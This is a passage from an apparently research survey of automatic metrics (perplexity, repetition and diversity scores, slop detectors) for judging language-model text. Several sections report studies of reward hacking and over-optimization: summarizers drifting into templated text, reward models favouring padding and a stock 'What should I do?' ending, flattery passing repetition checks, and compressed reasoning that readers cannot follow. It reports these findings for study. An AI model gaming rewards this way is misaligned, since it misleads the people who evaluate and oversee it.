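Within each method, the three strengths rank in opposite order on perplexity and fluency, a correlation of −1. Over all six rows the correlation is 0.03, because the ornate method has higher perplexity at every strength and is usually more fluent too. The same explanation fits Macocco and colleagues' result, because their 48 averages compare methods and models, not a range of strengths, and their fine-tuned models wrote in a more ornate style.

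The results for single methods are weaker support than they seem. Eshraghi and colleagues had no human or LLM judge, so their results show only that perplexity tracks the amount of steering. They also used a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, and limited how far steering could change the activations. Both measures make complete loops less likely. Without them, perplexity might rise as the text becomes odd and then fall once it starts to loop.

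Perplexity can mislead even when the model and method stay the same. In Izawa and colleagues' results for Qwen, adding and subtracting a steering vector raised perplexity by similar amounts but did very different amounts of harm, so the same perplexity could correspond to different coherence depending on the direction.

Braun and colleagues' plots for Llama 8B hint at a similar problem between vectors. Steering towards toxicity damaged the summaries much more than steering for sentiment, but the perplexity axis is labelled only up to 15 for toxicity, compared with 50 for sentiment. Axis range is a crude guide to perplexity because a few extreme values can stretch it. Still, lower perplexity for the more damaging vector would make sense if toxicity steering produced more loops. Braun and colleagues found that word-level distinct-2 was the most sensitive of their three reference-free scores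 at moderate steering strengths, ahead of perplexity and character-level distinct-2.

However, perplexity is sometimes useful for comparing methods. Izawa and colleagues tried steering at five places inside the model. Steering only three attention heads, small components that carry information between tokens, usually gave the best balance between persona and coherence, coming first in 11 of 12 comparisons for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. It also gave the best balance between persona and perplexity in most cases. Steering the main stream of activations after a full layer made coherence fall most steeply, and it also did badly on perplexity, especially when they subtracted the vector.

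So the simple explanation is only partly right. Perplexity seems to work when the compared texts have a similar style and length and degrade in the same way. That is more likely within one method, but it can also hold between closely related methods, and it can fail within a single method if steering produces disordered text at one strength and loops at the next. Macocco and colleagues suggest that perplexity may still be suitable for comparing models, but they found the correlation of 0 in that kind of comparison, across averages for different models and methods.

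A direct test would run several steering methods at several strengths on the same base models, then correlate perplexity with judged quality both within each method and across methods at a fixed strength. It would need to report loops and disordered text separately, because the rise in perplexity from disordered text could hide the fall from loops.

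## Over-optimized models: collapse, loops and reward gaming

Text from an over-optimized model can be very bad without repeating itself. In a set of examples published in 2020, repetition counts on single outputs look perfect, but perplexity and comparisons between outputs would have revealed the damage. Reward training can also make a model's answers alike, even when each one is good. Diversity scores have detected this similarity more clearly in short summaries than in longer answers. Padding and flattery are harder to detect because they barely change how often words repeat or how predictable the text is.

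### Summaries that got worse as the reward rose

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarizers against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty. Labellers then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

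The published example summaries come from a model with a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point. One begins "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Most of the others use the same template and misspellings, and end with a plea for help. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

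The table compares the first five examples with the human-written summaries of the same posts, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| Score | Over-optimized summaries | Human-written summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio of each summary | 0.94 to 1.00 | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| seq-rep-4 of each summary | 0 | 0 |
| Repeated four-word runs, all five pooled | 21% | 0% |

Repetition counts computed on one output at a time therefore score the damaged text at least as well as the human text. Pooling the summaries reveals the template, because all five contain the same six-word sequence beginning "want change this". Self-BLEU would also detect it.

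Perplexity would also have detected these summaries. They were limited to 48 tokens, so a divergence of 250 (assuming natural logarithms) is at least 5.2 per token. Log perplexity under the starting model is this per-token divergence plus the entropy of the outputs, so the perplexity must average at least 180, which would exceed even the lenient limit of 148 in *Look Before You Steer*. Milder over-optimization would be much harder to detect, because a divergence of 10 adds only about 0.2 per token, and a small loss of entropy could cancel that increase.

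Measuring similarity to the original post would probably not have detected the damage, since the summaries kept the gist. The MAUVE score would probably have dropped sharply, because every summary contained slang and misspellings that would distinguish it from human writing.

Stiennon and colleagues compared some easily computed scores with human choices, but on models they had not over-optimized. In each comparison, both summaries came from the same model at the same temperature. The table shows how often each score favoured the summary that a labeller preferred. Random guessing would match the labeller 50% of the time.

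| Score | Small supervised model | Large supervised model | Large reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | 61.9% | 54.3% | 47.3% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Length (longer is better) | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Large reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Another labeller | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |

On the reward-trained model's summaries, log probability and ROUGE did no better than guessing at which summary labellers preferred. Those summaries were harder to compare, since labellers also agreed less with one another, but the reward model still beat chance. Log probability favoured the shorter summary in about 70% of these pairs, which suggests that it was summed over the whole summary and, unlike perplexity, not divided by length.

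### Fluent answers with a high proxy reward

Gao and colleagues also studied best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold reward followed d(a − bd), where d is the square root of that divergence and a and b are constants, so it peaks at d = a/(2b).

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the answer chosen at several values of n and each answer's type-token ratio, calculated from word counts.

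| n | Chosen answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 | 0.78 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 | 0.82 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.92 |

The correct answer appears at n = 10, and further optimization replaces it with fluent sentences that don't solve the riddle. None of these answers repeats a four-word sequence. The pothole answer has a higher type-token ratio than the tornado answer, but both are wrong.

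The gold reward, a large model's score used in place of human judgement, is also wrong here, since it is higher for the pothole than for the sponge. Gao and colleagues caution that results for single questions are less regular than averages over many.

Perplexity would be less useful for best-of-n sampling than for the 2020 summaries, because every candidate is an ordinary sample from the unmodified model. Even choosing the best of 30,000 candidates produces a KL divergence from that model of only 9.3 nats for the whole answer. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model than best-of-n does to reach a similar reward, so the same divergence can correspond to different amounts of over-optimization depending on the method.

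Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Quality, as measured by GPT-4's preferences, fit the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning.

### Why single-output scores can improve during collapse

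Let f(y) be any score that takes one output at a time. A model's average score for a prompt x is

Σ_y π(y|x) f(y)

A model's average fluency score weights each output's score by how often the model gives that output, so it can never exceed the score of the best output. A model that always gives that output reaches the maximum. For example, if three equally good answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for fluency, a model that gives each equally often averages 0.8, while a model that has collapsed onto the first averages 0.9.

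In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), Qwen3-8B named only about 18 different shades when asked 100 times to name a shade of blue. A new training method raised this to 40. Scoring the fluency of a single answer could not reveal this difference, because one shade is as good an answer as another.

The same problem can affect the reward. In their persona experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues used a rule-based reward of 1 for any correctly formatted persona and 0 otherwise, so a model that always wrote the same correctly formatted persona would get a perfect reward. They measured variety by generating 10,000 personas and dividing the number of different names, cities or occupations by the number of valid outputs. Raising the sampling temperature did not solve the problem, because quality fell sharply.

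Task accuracy can also fail to reveal a collapse. *Evaluation Blindness* cites a case reported in another paper, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluations while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. It does not explain how diversity was measured.

Single-output scores can still hint at collapse if researchers measure how much they vary across repeated answers to one prompt. Identical answers have identical lengths and perplexities, so the variation falls to zero. But if a model keeps rewording the same idea, its scores can still vary, as they would for the paraphrase set.

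*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes a feedback loop that could produce such a collapse. In its simplified model, the log ratio of two answers' probabilities changes at the rate p_i a_i − p_j a_j, where p is an answer's probability and a is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose two good answers with reward 1 have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a bad answer with reward 0 has a probability of 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so a is 0.2 for both good answers. The log ratio of the more common good answer to the other then grows at a rate of 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, even though both earn the same reward.

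If every possible answer has the same reward, a is zero for all of them, so the equation predicts no change that could start the loop. In real training, random sampling can still shift the balance between answers.

### Less variety in summaries, mixed results elsewhere

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured how varied a model's outputs were before and after reward training. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it further against a reward model. Each version generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1.

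They used three diversity scores:

- EAD, averaged over runs of one to five words, measured wording.
- One minus the average Sentence-BERT similarity measured meaning.
- A score based on natural language inference (NLI) used a classifier to count how often sentences from different outputs contradicted or implied one another.

Kirk and colleagues applied each score in two ways. The per-input version compares the 16 summaries of each post, then averages over the posts. The across-input version compares 500 summaries, one per post, and can reveal a style that the model uses whatever the prompt.

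Reward training greatly reduced variety among outputs for the same input, as measured by both EAD and Sentence-BERT. Variety across inputs fell much less. The NLI score showed no meaningful difference either way, perhaps because summaries of the same post rarely contradict each other even when their wording and emphasis vary.

Using the reward model to choose the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model did not reduce across-input variety on EAD or Sentence-BERT. The reward model alone therefore cannot explain the drop across inputs, and something about training against it must contribute.

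Length may explain part of the EAD result. Sixteen short summaries contain only several hundred words, and EAD corrects very little for length in a pool that small. If the reward-trained summaries were longer, as Kirk and colleagues say is common, their EAD would fall even if they were just as varied. Length probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Sentence-BERT diversity also dropped sharply.

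Kirk and colleagues made the same comparison on instruction following and, in initial experiments, found no meaningful differences in diversity between the models. They suspect that the diversity scores work better on short outputs, and that longer answers from reward-trained models distort the comparison. The result therefore does not show that instruction-following models keep their diversity.

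A later study, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), found a similar contrast between tasks when it measured per-input EAD after each stage of training. The table shows some of its results for a model trained to answer without a separate reasoning stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers without a reward model.

| Training stage | Reddit summaries | CNN/Daily Mail news summaries | XSum news summaries | Alpaca instructions | Stories |
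|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 0.68 | 1.16 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| DPO | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.05 |
| Final model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 1.02 |

Variety fell by about a third on the XSum summaries, mostly during preference training with DPO. On the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, the largest drop came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. On the Alpaca instructions, the final model scored higher for variety than the base model. Preference training is therefore not the only cause of lost variety, and whether and when variety falls depends on the task.

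EAD scores can exceed 1 because the formula overestimates how often long n-grams repeat. With a vocabulary of 30,522 single words, a pool of 20,000 different four-word sequences scores 1.36, while a pool of 1,000 different ones scores 1.02. EAD can therefore favour longer answers when it includes long n-grams, which is another reason for caution about comparisons on stories and instructions.

Variety in wording and variety in meaning can also move in opposite directions. The survey *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) lists a study by Guo and colleagues in which instruction tuning tended to increase variety in vocabulary but reduce variety in meaning. It also lists a study of computer code by Shypula and colleagues that counted only valid programs when measuring variety in meaning. In that study, preference-tuned models varied their wording less but produced more distinct valid programs,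 mainly because more of their programs were valid.

Attempts to restore variety are also hard to evaluate with diversity metrics. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that its method surpassed supervised fine-tuning on EAD and Self-BLEU in an instruction-following task. Those gains could reflect new ideas or just new wording, so they need a separate check on meaning.

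None of the experiments described here compares simple automatic metrics with human ratings on over-optimized text. Stiennon and colleagues collected human preferences for their over-optimized summaries but tested log probability and ROUGE on other models. Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of human raters. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge quality and relied on Tevet and Berant's earlier tests to justify their diversity scores.

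### Whether a KL penalty preserves variety

Kirk and colleagues found that raising the KL penalty reduced both performance and per-input variety, even though a stronger penalty should keep a model closer to its more varied starting point.

*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) reports a more favourable result with a different training method. The language model writes a batch of answers, a reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on that answer with a KL penalty. To detect reward hacking, the researchers measured the similarity between outputs using METEOR, a translation metric that matches words, word stems and synonyms. They report that the penalty greatly reduced this similarity, with some loss of reward.

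The two penalties measure divergence in opposite directions, which may help explain the conflict. Kirk and colleagues used KL(π‖π₀), which averages over outputs from the model in training, while Mukobi and colleagues used KL(π₀‖π), which averages over outputs from the original model.

| New model's probabilities | KL(π‖π₀) | KL(π₀‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
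| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.69 | infinite |

The usual penalty levels off at 0.69, so a large enough reward can outweigh it even when one answer disappears. The SuperHF penalty grows without limit as an answer's probability approaches zero, so it guards against collapse more directly, although the training methods also differ in other ways.

METEOR similarity is also an indirect measure of reward hacking. It would flag the template in the 2020 summaries, but it would miss a model that exploits the reward with a different false claim each time. It could also flag legitimate similarity, such as the same standard refusal given to several harmful requests.

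### Too uniform or too varied

Most diversity scores do not show how much variety a task should have. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with people by measuring how often two independent answers to the same prompt match. For exact matches, this collision probability is

C = Σ_y π(y|x)²

The collision ratio R is the model's C divided by the human C. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too repetitive, and a ratio below 1 means they are too varied. If people choose equally among four answers, their C is 0.25. A model that gives the same four answers with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has a C of 0.52, so R is 2.1. A model that chooses equally among eight answers has an R of 0.5, but people might never give the extra four.

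Skobelev and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models on opinion surveys and programming problems. For programs, they measured similarity in code structure instead of exact matches. Before further training, three of the four models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on the surveys. On programming, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people did. Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios closer to 1, whether they started above or below it.

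The researchers also proved that the error, the difference between the two collision probabilities, is at most the square root of KL(p‖q), where p is the human distribution and q is the model's. A divergence of 0.04 guarantees a difference of at most 0.2. But long answers can easily have a divergence above 1, and the limit is then uninformative because collision probabilities never differ by more than 1.

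These experiments show that a higher diversity score is not always better. Matching the human collision rate doesn't guarantee good outputs either, since a model could match it with four different wrong answers. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, so they do not show that human data would repair an over-optimized model.

### Loops and hard-to-read reasoning

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming often rewards only the final answer, so the reward does not directly require the preceding reasoning to be readable, or even intelligible to people or other models.

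Repetition counts should easily detect a reasoning loop that continues until the model runs out of tokens. Suppose a model reasons normally for 400 words, then repeats the same 20-word check until the text reaches 8,000 words. Only about 420 of the 7,997 four-word runs would be distinct, so seq-rep-4 would be 0.95. Perplexity would fall, as it does in other loops.

A proof that checks ten similar cases may repeat most of its wording and still make progress, so a repetition limit based on successful solutions to similar problems would be better than one based on ordinary prose.

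To detect loops in hidden reasoning, a researcher also has to apply the score to that reasoning. *Forty Shades of Blue* removes hidden reasoning before measuring the similarity of answers. That makes sense for studying variety in the answers, but a loop in the removed text would not affect the score.

Reasoning can be unreadable without repeating anything. A model multiplying 17 by 24 might write "17 24 → 340 68 → 408 ok". The calculation is correct, but readers have to work out that 340 and 68 are the partial products 17 × 20 and 17 × 4. A longer trace in this style could become impossible to follow while keeping a high type-token ratio, as the over-optimized summaries did.

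Perplexity might rise as the reasoning becomes more compressed, but unfamiliar notation would also raise it. A scoring model from a later stage of the same training might assign low perplexity to the private shorthand, so an earlier version of the model would be a better scorer. Even then, high perplexity would only identify traces worth reading, because it doesn't measure whether a person can follow them.

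Output diversity can also change during the training of reasoning models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that the final training stage lowered a reasoning model's EAD by 0.03 to 0.08 on all eight datasets shown. When the model answered without a chain of thought after supervised fine-tuning, its EAD was 0.05 to 0.07 higher on three datasets and differed by no more than 0.02 on the others. These scores measure differences between outputs, so they cannot show whether the reasoning became harder to read.

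### Padding, flattery and fixed formats

Being longer is the best-documented way for fluent text to gain reward. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether the reward model gave the edited version a higher score. The large reward model did so for 89% of the edits that lengthened a summary, about as often as human evaluators preferred them. For edits that shortened a summary, the figure was only about 65%, compared with 76% for human evaluators.

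The reward-trained models also wrote longer summaries. On news articles, the large supervised model averaged 127 characters per summary and the reward-trained model averaged 175. People preferred the longer summaries partly because they covered more. On Reddit posts, length explained about a third of the reward-trained model's advantage over the supervised one.

Gao and colleagues observed models writing very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They explain that if longer answers are usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, correcting for length during training did not relieve over-optimization and may have made it worse.

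Padding usually lowers the type-token ratio, but so does useful detail. A more direct method is to compare answer lengths before and after training, then check whether people still prefer the longer answers when the shorter ones contain the same information.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward models on deliberately poor summaries:

- The large reward model scored a post's title above the same title written twice in only 58% of cases, although the smaller one did so in 85%. Repetition counts would easily catch this trick. The healthy sentence written twice has a seq-rep-4 of 0.43.
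- The smaller reward model usually gave a higher score to summaries with "What should I do?" added at the end, even on a forum for embarrassing stories where people were not asking for advice. It favoured the unaltered summary only 34% of the time. The large reward model did so 75% of the time.

The added question is grammatical and does not repeat anything within one summary. It becomes noticeable when many summaries end the same way, so measuring self-repetition across outputs should detect it better than counting repetitions within each text.

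Flattery can change the scores just as little. If each answer in the paraphrase set began with "What a great question!", the pooled distinct-4 would fall only from 1.00 to 0.94. Self-repetition would flag the phrase in all four answers. Neither score would detect flattery that uses different words each time or agrees with a user's false belief. If a user believed that bakery rolls cure infections, the false sentence would be a flattering answer with perfect repetition scores.

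Human ratings do not always solve this problem. Gao and colleagues point out that labellers may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. A reward model trained on those choices would learn the same mistake, and a fluency or diversity metric that agreed well with the labellers would share it.

Metrics that take little compute can themselves be gamed. Stiennon and colleagues used ROUGE to choose the best summary from up to 2,048 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, human preference for the chosen summaries peaked earlier, and at a much lower level, than when they chose with a reward model.

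Optimizing a diversity score can also degrade outputs. *Forty Shades of Blue* rewards an answer for the distance between its embedding and that of the nearest other answer. This reward alone could encourage irrelevant text, unnecessary length or a switch to another language, so the method gives it only to answers above a quality threshold and penalizes excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting. The reported gains in embedding diversity are weaker evidence than they appear, because the training rewarded a closely related score. The count of 40 shades of blue is easier to interpret, since anyone can check whether the answers name different shades.

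## Fluent text that is empty, formulaic or false

A text with good grammar and a varied vocabulary can still convey almost no information, fail to answer the question, follow a stock pattern or state something false. Scores based on word counts mostly miss these faults, and scores based on grammar detect them only somewhat better than guessing. Human judgement is also a weaker standard for these faults. Professional editors disagree about which texts are bad overall, and raters who are short of time often accept a wrong answer when a persuasive argument supports it.

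### Why word counts cannot measure truth

Changing "most" to "no" in "The bakery at dawn sells two warm rolls that cure most infections" removes the false medical claim. Neither twelve-word version repeats a word, so both get perfect repetition scores.

A true statement and a false one can use the same words. "Antibiotics cure infections that rolls cannot" is true, and "Rolls cure infections that antibiotics cannot" is false. Any score calculated from word counts is the same for both, including the output of a classifier trained on those counts. The two sentences also have the same grammar, so counting parts of speech doesn't distinguish them either.

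Perplexity can differ between true and false claims, but it measures how predictable a claim is. A popular misconception may be more predictable than its correction, and an accurate report of a surprising event may be less predictable than an invented report of an ordinary one. Checking a claim requires something outside the text, such as a source document or a known answer.

### What professional editors call slop

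"Slop" is a popular word for low-quality AI text, but it has no agreed definition. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people to define it, most of them from language technology, writing and related fields. Relevance came up in nine definitions, and factual errors and repetition in seven each. The researchers sorted the answers into seven faults under three themes. The examples below come from their guide for annotators, and some are shortened.

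| Theme | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Low density | "In today's fast-paced modern world of cutting-edge technology and innovation…" |
| Information utility | Irrelevance | Listing the health benefits of running when someone asks how to improve a marathon time |
| Information quality | Factual error | Citing a Harvard researcher who doesn't exist |
| Information quality | Bias, or a missing point of view | "The economic policy changes of 2023 were universally beneficial." |
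| Style quality | Repetitive or formulaic structure | Introducing one expert after another with the same kind of phrase |
| Style quality | Incoherence | Moving from climate change to polar bears to melting ice cream |
| Style quality | Wrong tone, including unnatural or wordy language | "The earthen area that formerly held the puddle was now dry." |

Simple counts miss several of these examples. The full low-density sentence has 33 words, 29 of them different, for a type-token ratio of 0.88. The two plain sentences about the bakery and the old bridge scored 0.79, although they are shorter and contain more information. The counts also miss the guide's own example of repetition, which uses "success", "successfully" and "successful" in three consecutive sentences, because a program treats these as three different words. Its type-token ratio is 0.81, and no four-word run occurs twice.

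Five professional copy-editors tried out the guide and then met to discuss how to apply it. For the main work, three of them each read 71 news articles and 41 short answers to questions. People wrote some of the articles, and Claude, GPT-4o and o1-pro wrote the others, sometimes with instructions to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. Models wrote the answers in response to real Bing searches, drawing on web pages. The articles averaged 871 words and the answers 55.

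The editors first judged whether each text was slop overall, and on average they labelled 36% of the articles as slop. They then marked the faulty passages and named the faults. In a regression by Shaib and colleagues, all seven faults predicted the overall verdict. The strongest predictors were irrelevance (a coefficient of 0.06), low density and wrong tone (0.05 each).

Those coefficients are too close together for their order to mean much. The differences between the two kinds of text are more useful. The significant predictors were incoherence, tone, density, relevance and bias in news articles, and factual errors and poor structure in the short answers. That makes sense, since a 55-word answer has little room for padding, and one false statement may ruin it.

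### How well programs and LLM judges find slop

Shaib and colleagues next tried to predict the overall verdict from features that a program can calculate. The syntax features included the share of each part of speech, the length of noun phrases and the depth of each sentence's grammatical structure. The lexical features included word lengths and the share of words that occur only once. A third set contained existing metrics, such as gzip ratios, readability formulas, text length and the average negative log probability under GPT-2, which determines perplexity.

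Syntax features alone gave the best result, with an AUROC of 0.64 in one linear model and 0.68 in another. A detector with an AUROC of 0.68 scores a slop text higher than a clean one in about two out of three pairs, which would be of little use for flagging single outputs. The margins of error were wide (0.06 and 0.09), so it is uncertain whether syntax features are better than the other metrics, and on the news articles alone the existing metrics did best. The researchers found no reliable automatic measure of relevance or coherence, so they left both to the editors, along with factual accuracy.

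Counts of parts of speech could give some information about tone. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared essays that people wrote themselves with essays written with an LLM. The essays written with an LLM had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives, and they contained less personal experience and more impersonal argument. Counting parts of speech takes little compute, but interpreting the counts would require knowing what the text is for, because an impersonal style is a fault in a travel blog but normal in a laboratory report.

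LLM judges did no better, even with the full guide in their instructions. In the table, precision is the share of the texts a judge flagged as slop that the editors also called slop, and recall is the share of the texts the editors called slop that the judge flagged.

| Judge | Texts it called slop | Precision | Recall | Kappa with the editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
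| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| o3-mini | 7% | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The judges flagged far too few texts as slop, given that the editors labelled about 34% of the texts in this comparison that way. GPT-5's precision of 0.38 was also barely better than the roughly 0.34 expected from picking texts at random. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may do better.

Asking about one fault at a time seemed to help. GPT-5 then marked at least one passage in 80% of the news articles, and the editors did so in 82%. The model's precision was 0.81 and its recall was 0.83. Marking 80% of the articles at random would give a precision of about 0.82 and a recall of about 0.80, so these figures don't support Shaib and colleagues' conclusion that the model largely agrees with people about which articles contain faults.

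### Is the label too vague to predict?

On the overall verdict, the three pairs of editors had kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, so one editor's verdict was almost no help in predicting another's. This disagreement limits how well any detector can match the verdicts, and an AUROC of 0.68 might be close to the best that any method could achieve on such a label.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer is much more common than the other, so the researchers also reported Gwet's AC1. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of texts with the label. In the earlier example of two raters who each call 5 texts in 100 broken, kappa is slightly below zero, but AC1 is 0.89. On the slop verdict, AC1 was also low, at 0.07 to 0.21.

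The editors agreed more about where the faults were. Depending on the pair, 64% to 80% of the text one editor marked overlapped with the other's marks. Some of that overlap is due to chance, because an editor who marks a lot of text will cover much of what anyone else marks. One editor marked an average of 12.6 passages per news article, while another marked 3.7.

Agreement on the individual faults depends heavily on the measure.

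| Fault | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Bias | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Low density | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Incoherence | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Wrong tone | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Poor structure | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Shaib and colleagues treat the first four as dependable because their AC1 is above 0.5. But a high AC1 can come mostly from texts in which neither editor marked the fault. Agreement between pairs of editors is more informative. On factual errors, two editors had a kappa of 0.51, which is moderate agreement, while the third had kappas of about 0.01 and 0.02 with the other two. So some editors can identify factual errors consistently, but the three did not all look for them in the same way.

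So the vague label explains part of the poor results, but not the judges' failure to find the faulty passages, where the editors' marks overlapped much more with each other. Only about 14% of the text that GPT-5 marked matched the editors' marks, and it found about 11% of what they had marked. Adding up to five worked examples to the prompt hardly changed this. The overlap among editors was calculated somewhat differently from the overlap between GPT-5 and the editors, but the gap is wide.

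A better test would have detectors look for specific faults and compare their findings with the judgments of editors who had shown they could agree on those faults. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) gives another reason to test for specific faults. Many LLM judges gave a peer review a significantly different score when its wording changed but its content did not, and more fluent or better organized versions often scored higher. Judgments about concrete content were more stable than judgments of overall quality.

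### Sentence patterns that distinct-n misses

Formulaic writing can repeat a sentence pattern without repeating the words. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, call such a pattern a syntactic template: a sequence of parts of speech that recurs at least a set number of times in a collection of texts. Their software labels each word with its part of speech, then looks for the 100 most frequent sequences of a given length, from four to eight labels. These two sentences, for example, have the same pattern:

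| Article or similar | Adjective | Noun | Verb | Article or similar | Adjective | Noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | young | director | delivers | a | poignant | drama |
| This | small | bakery | makes | an | excellent | loaf |

The sentences share no words, so their pooled distinct-n is 1.00 for every n and their Self-BLEU is 0. Replacing each word with its part of speech makes the sentences identical, so pooled distinct-4 falls to 0.50 and Self-BLEU rises to 1.

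Language models repeat many sequences of parts of speech, called templates, when they summarize film reviews. In 500 summaries by the model OLMo-7B, the sequence in "creates a unique and intense viewing" (verb, article, adjective, "and", adjective, noun) appeared 103 times. Across the models tested, 95% of the film summaries contained at least one six-word template, compared with 38% of the human-written texts.

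Longer texts have more chances to contain a template, so Shaib and colleagues also divided the number of templates by the number of words. The table shows both measures for three of the models and for human-written summaries. Cochrane reviews summarize medical evidence.

| Writer | Films: share with a template | Films: templates per 100 words | News: share | News: per 100 words | Cochrane: share | Cochrane: per 100 words |
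|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.4% | 4.0 | 36.0% | 1.3 | 83.3% | 4.9 |
| OLMo-7B | 97.0% | 4.1 | 91.2% | 2.5 | 74.0% | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 4.1 | 91.0% | 2.6 | 95.7% | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 99.2% | 15.1 | 83.2% | 2.4 | 99.5% | 3.0 |

Length explains much of the gap on films. GPT-4o's summaries were about twice as likely as human ones to contain a template, but had almost the same number of templates per 100 words. On news, the models used templates about twice as often as people did, even after correcting for length. On the medical reviews, people used templates more than the models did, because the genre is formulaic. A high template rate therefore suggests a problem only if it is higher than the rate in good writing of the same kind.

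Shaib and colleagues tried several temperatures and nucleus thresholds with OLMo, and between 96% and 98% of the film summaries still contained a template. A higher temperature can therefore improve distinct-n without removing the sentence patterns.

Templates can come from pre-training, so their presence doesn't necessarily mean that reward training or steering has damaged a model. About 75% of OLMo's templates were among the most common patterns in a sample of its pre-training text, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences that were not templates. Some difference is expected, because patterns that are common in one large body of English tend to be common in another. But OLMo already predicted the templates better than other sequences at its first saved checkpoint, long before any preference training. To measure what later training or steering added, a researcher would need the unmodified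 model's template rate on the same prompts.

Current models combine a varied vocabulary with formulaic writing. For *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) had 18 models write emails, essays, social posts and workplace messages, with up to ten attempts at each of 112 tasks. They measured vocabulary with MTLD, which is roughly how many words a text runs before its type-token ratio falls below a fixed level. Every model scored higher than the human texts in all four categories, so a check for low MTLD would have flagged the human texts rather than the models'. The human texts were old emails, blogs, tweets and chat messages, not answers to the same tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

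Hadad and colleagues found a similar combination in longer texts. GPT models used a comparatively varied vocabulary, yet gzip compressed their writing more than human writing, which suggests that the regularity is in the structure rather than in repeated words. The difference largely disappeared in short social media posts. The researchers warn that compression does not measure quality or truth.

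*SlopBench* measures formula more directly, by comparing the first five words of a model's answers to the same task. If p is the share of answers with the most common opening and N is the number of answers, the score is

100 × (p − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

The subtraction gives a score of 0 to a model that never repeats an opening. If four answers out of ten start with the same five words, the score is 33. The match must be exact, so "Thanks for sending this over" and "Thank you for sending this" count as different openings.

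Lists of telltale phrases are less reliable. Roongta and colleagues found that the typical model used "delve", "tapestry" and "hope this email finds you" no more often than people did. Only em dashes were much more common in model text than in human text in all four categories, and the age of the human texts may partly explain this.

Some formulas span several sentences. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) found that the vast majority of LLM replies to people seeking empathy followed one plan: they restated what the person said and validated their feelings, then moved on to advice and information. Metrics that count repeated words or parts of speech may not detect such a plan. People's ratings would not have revealed it either because, as the title indicates, people liked the replies.

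### Wrong answers that convince people

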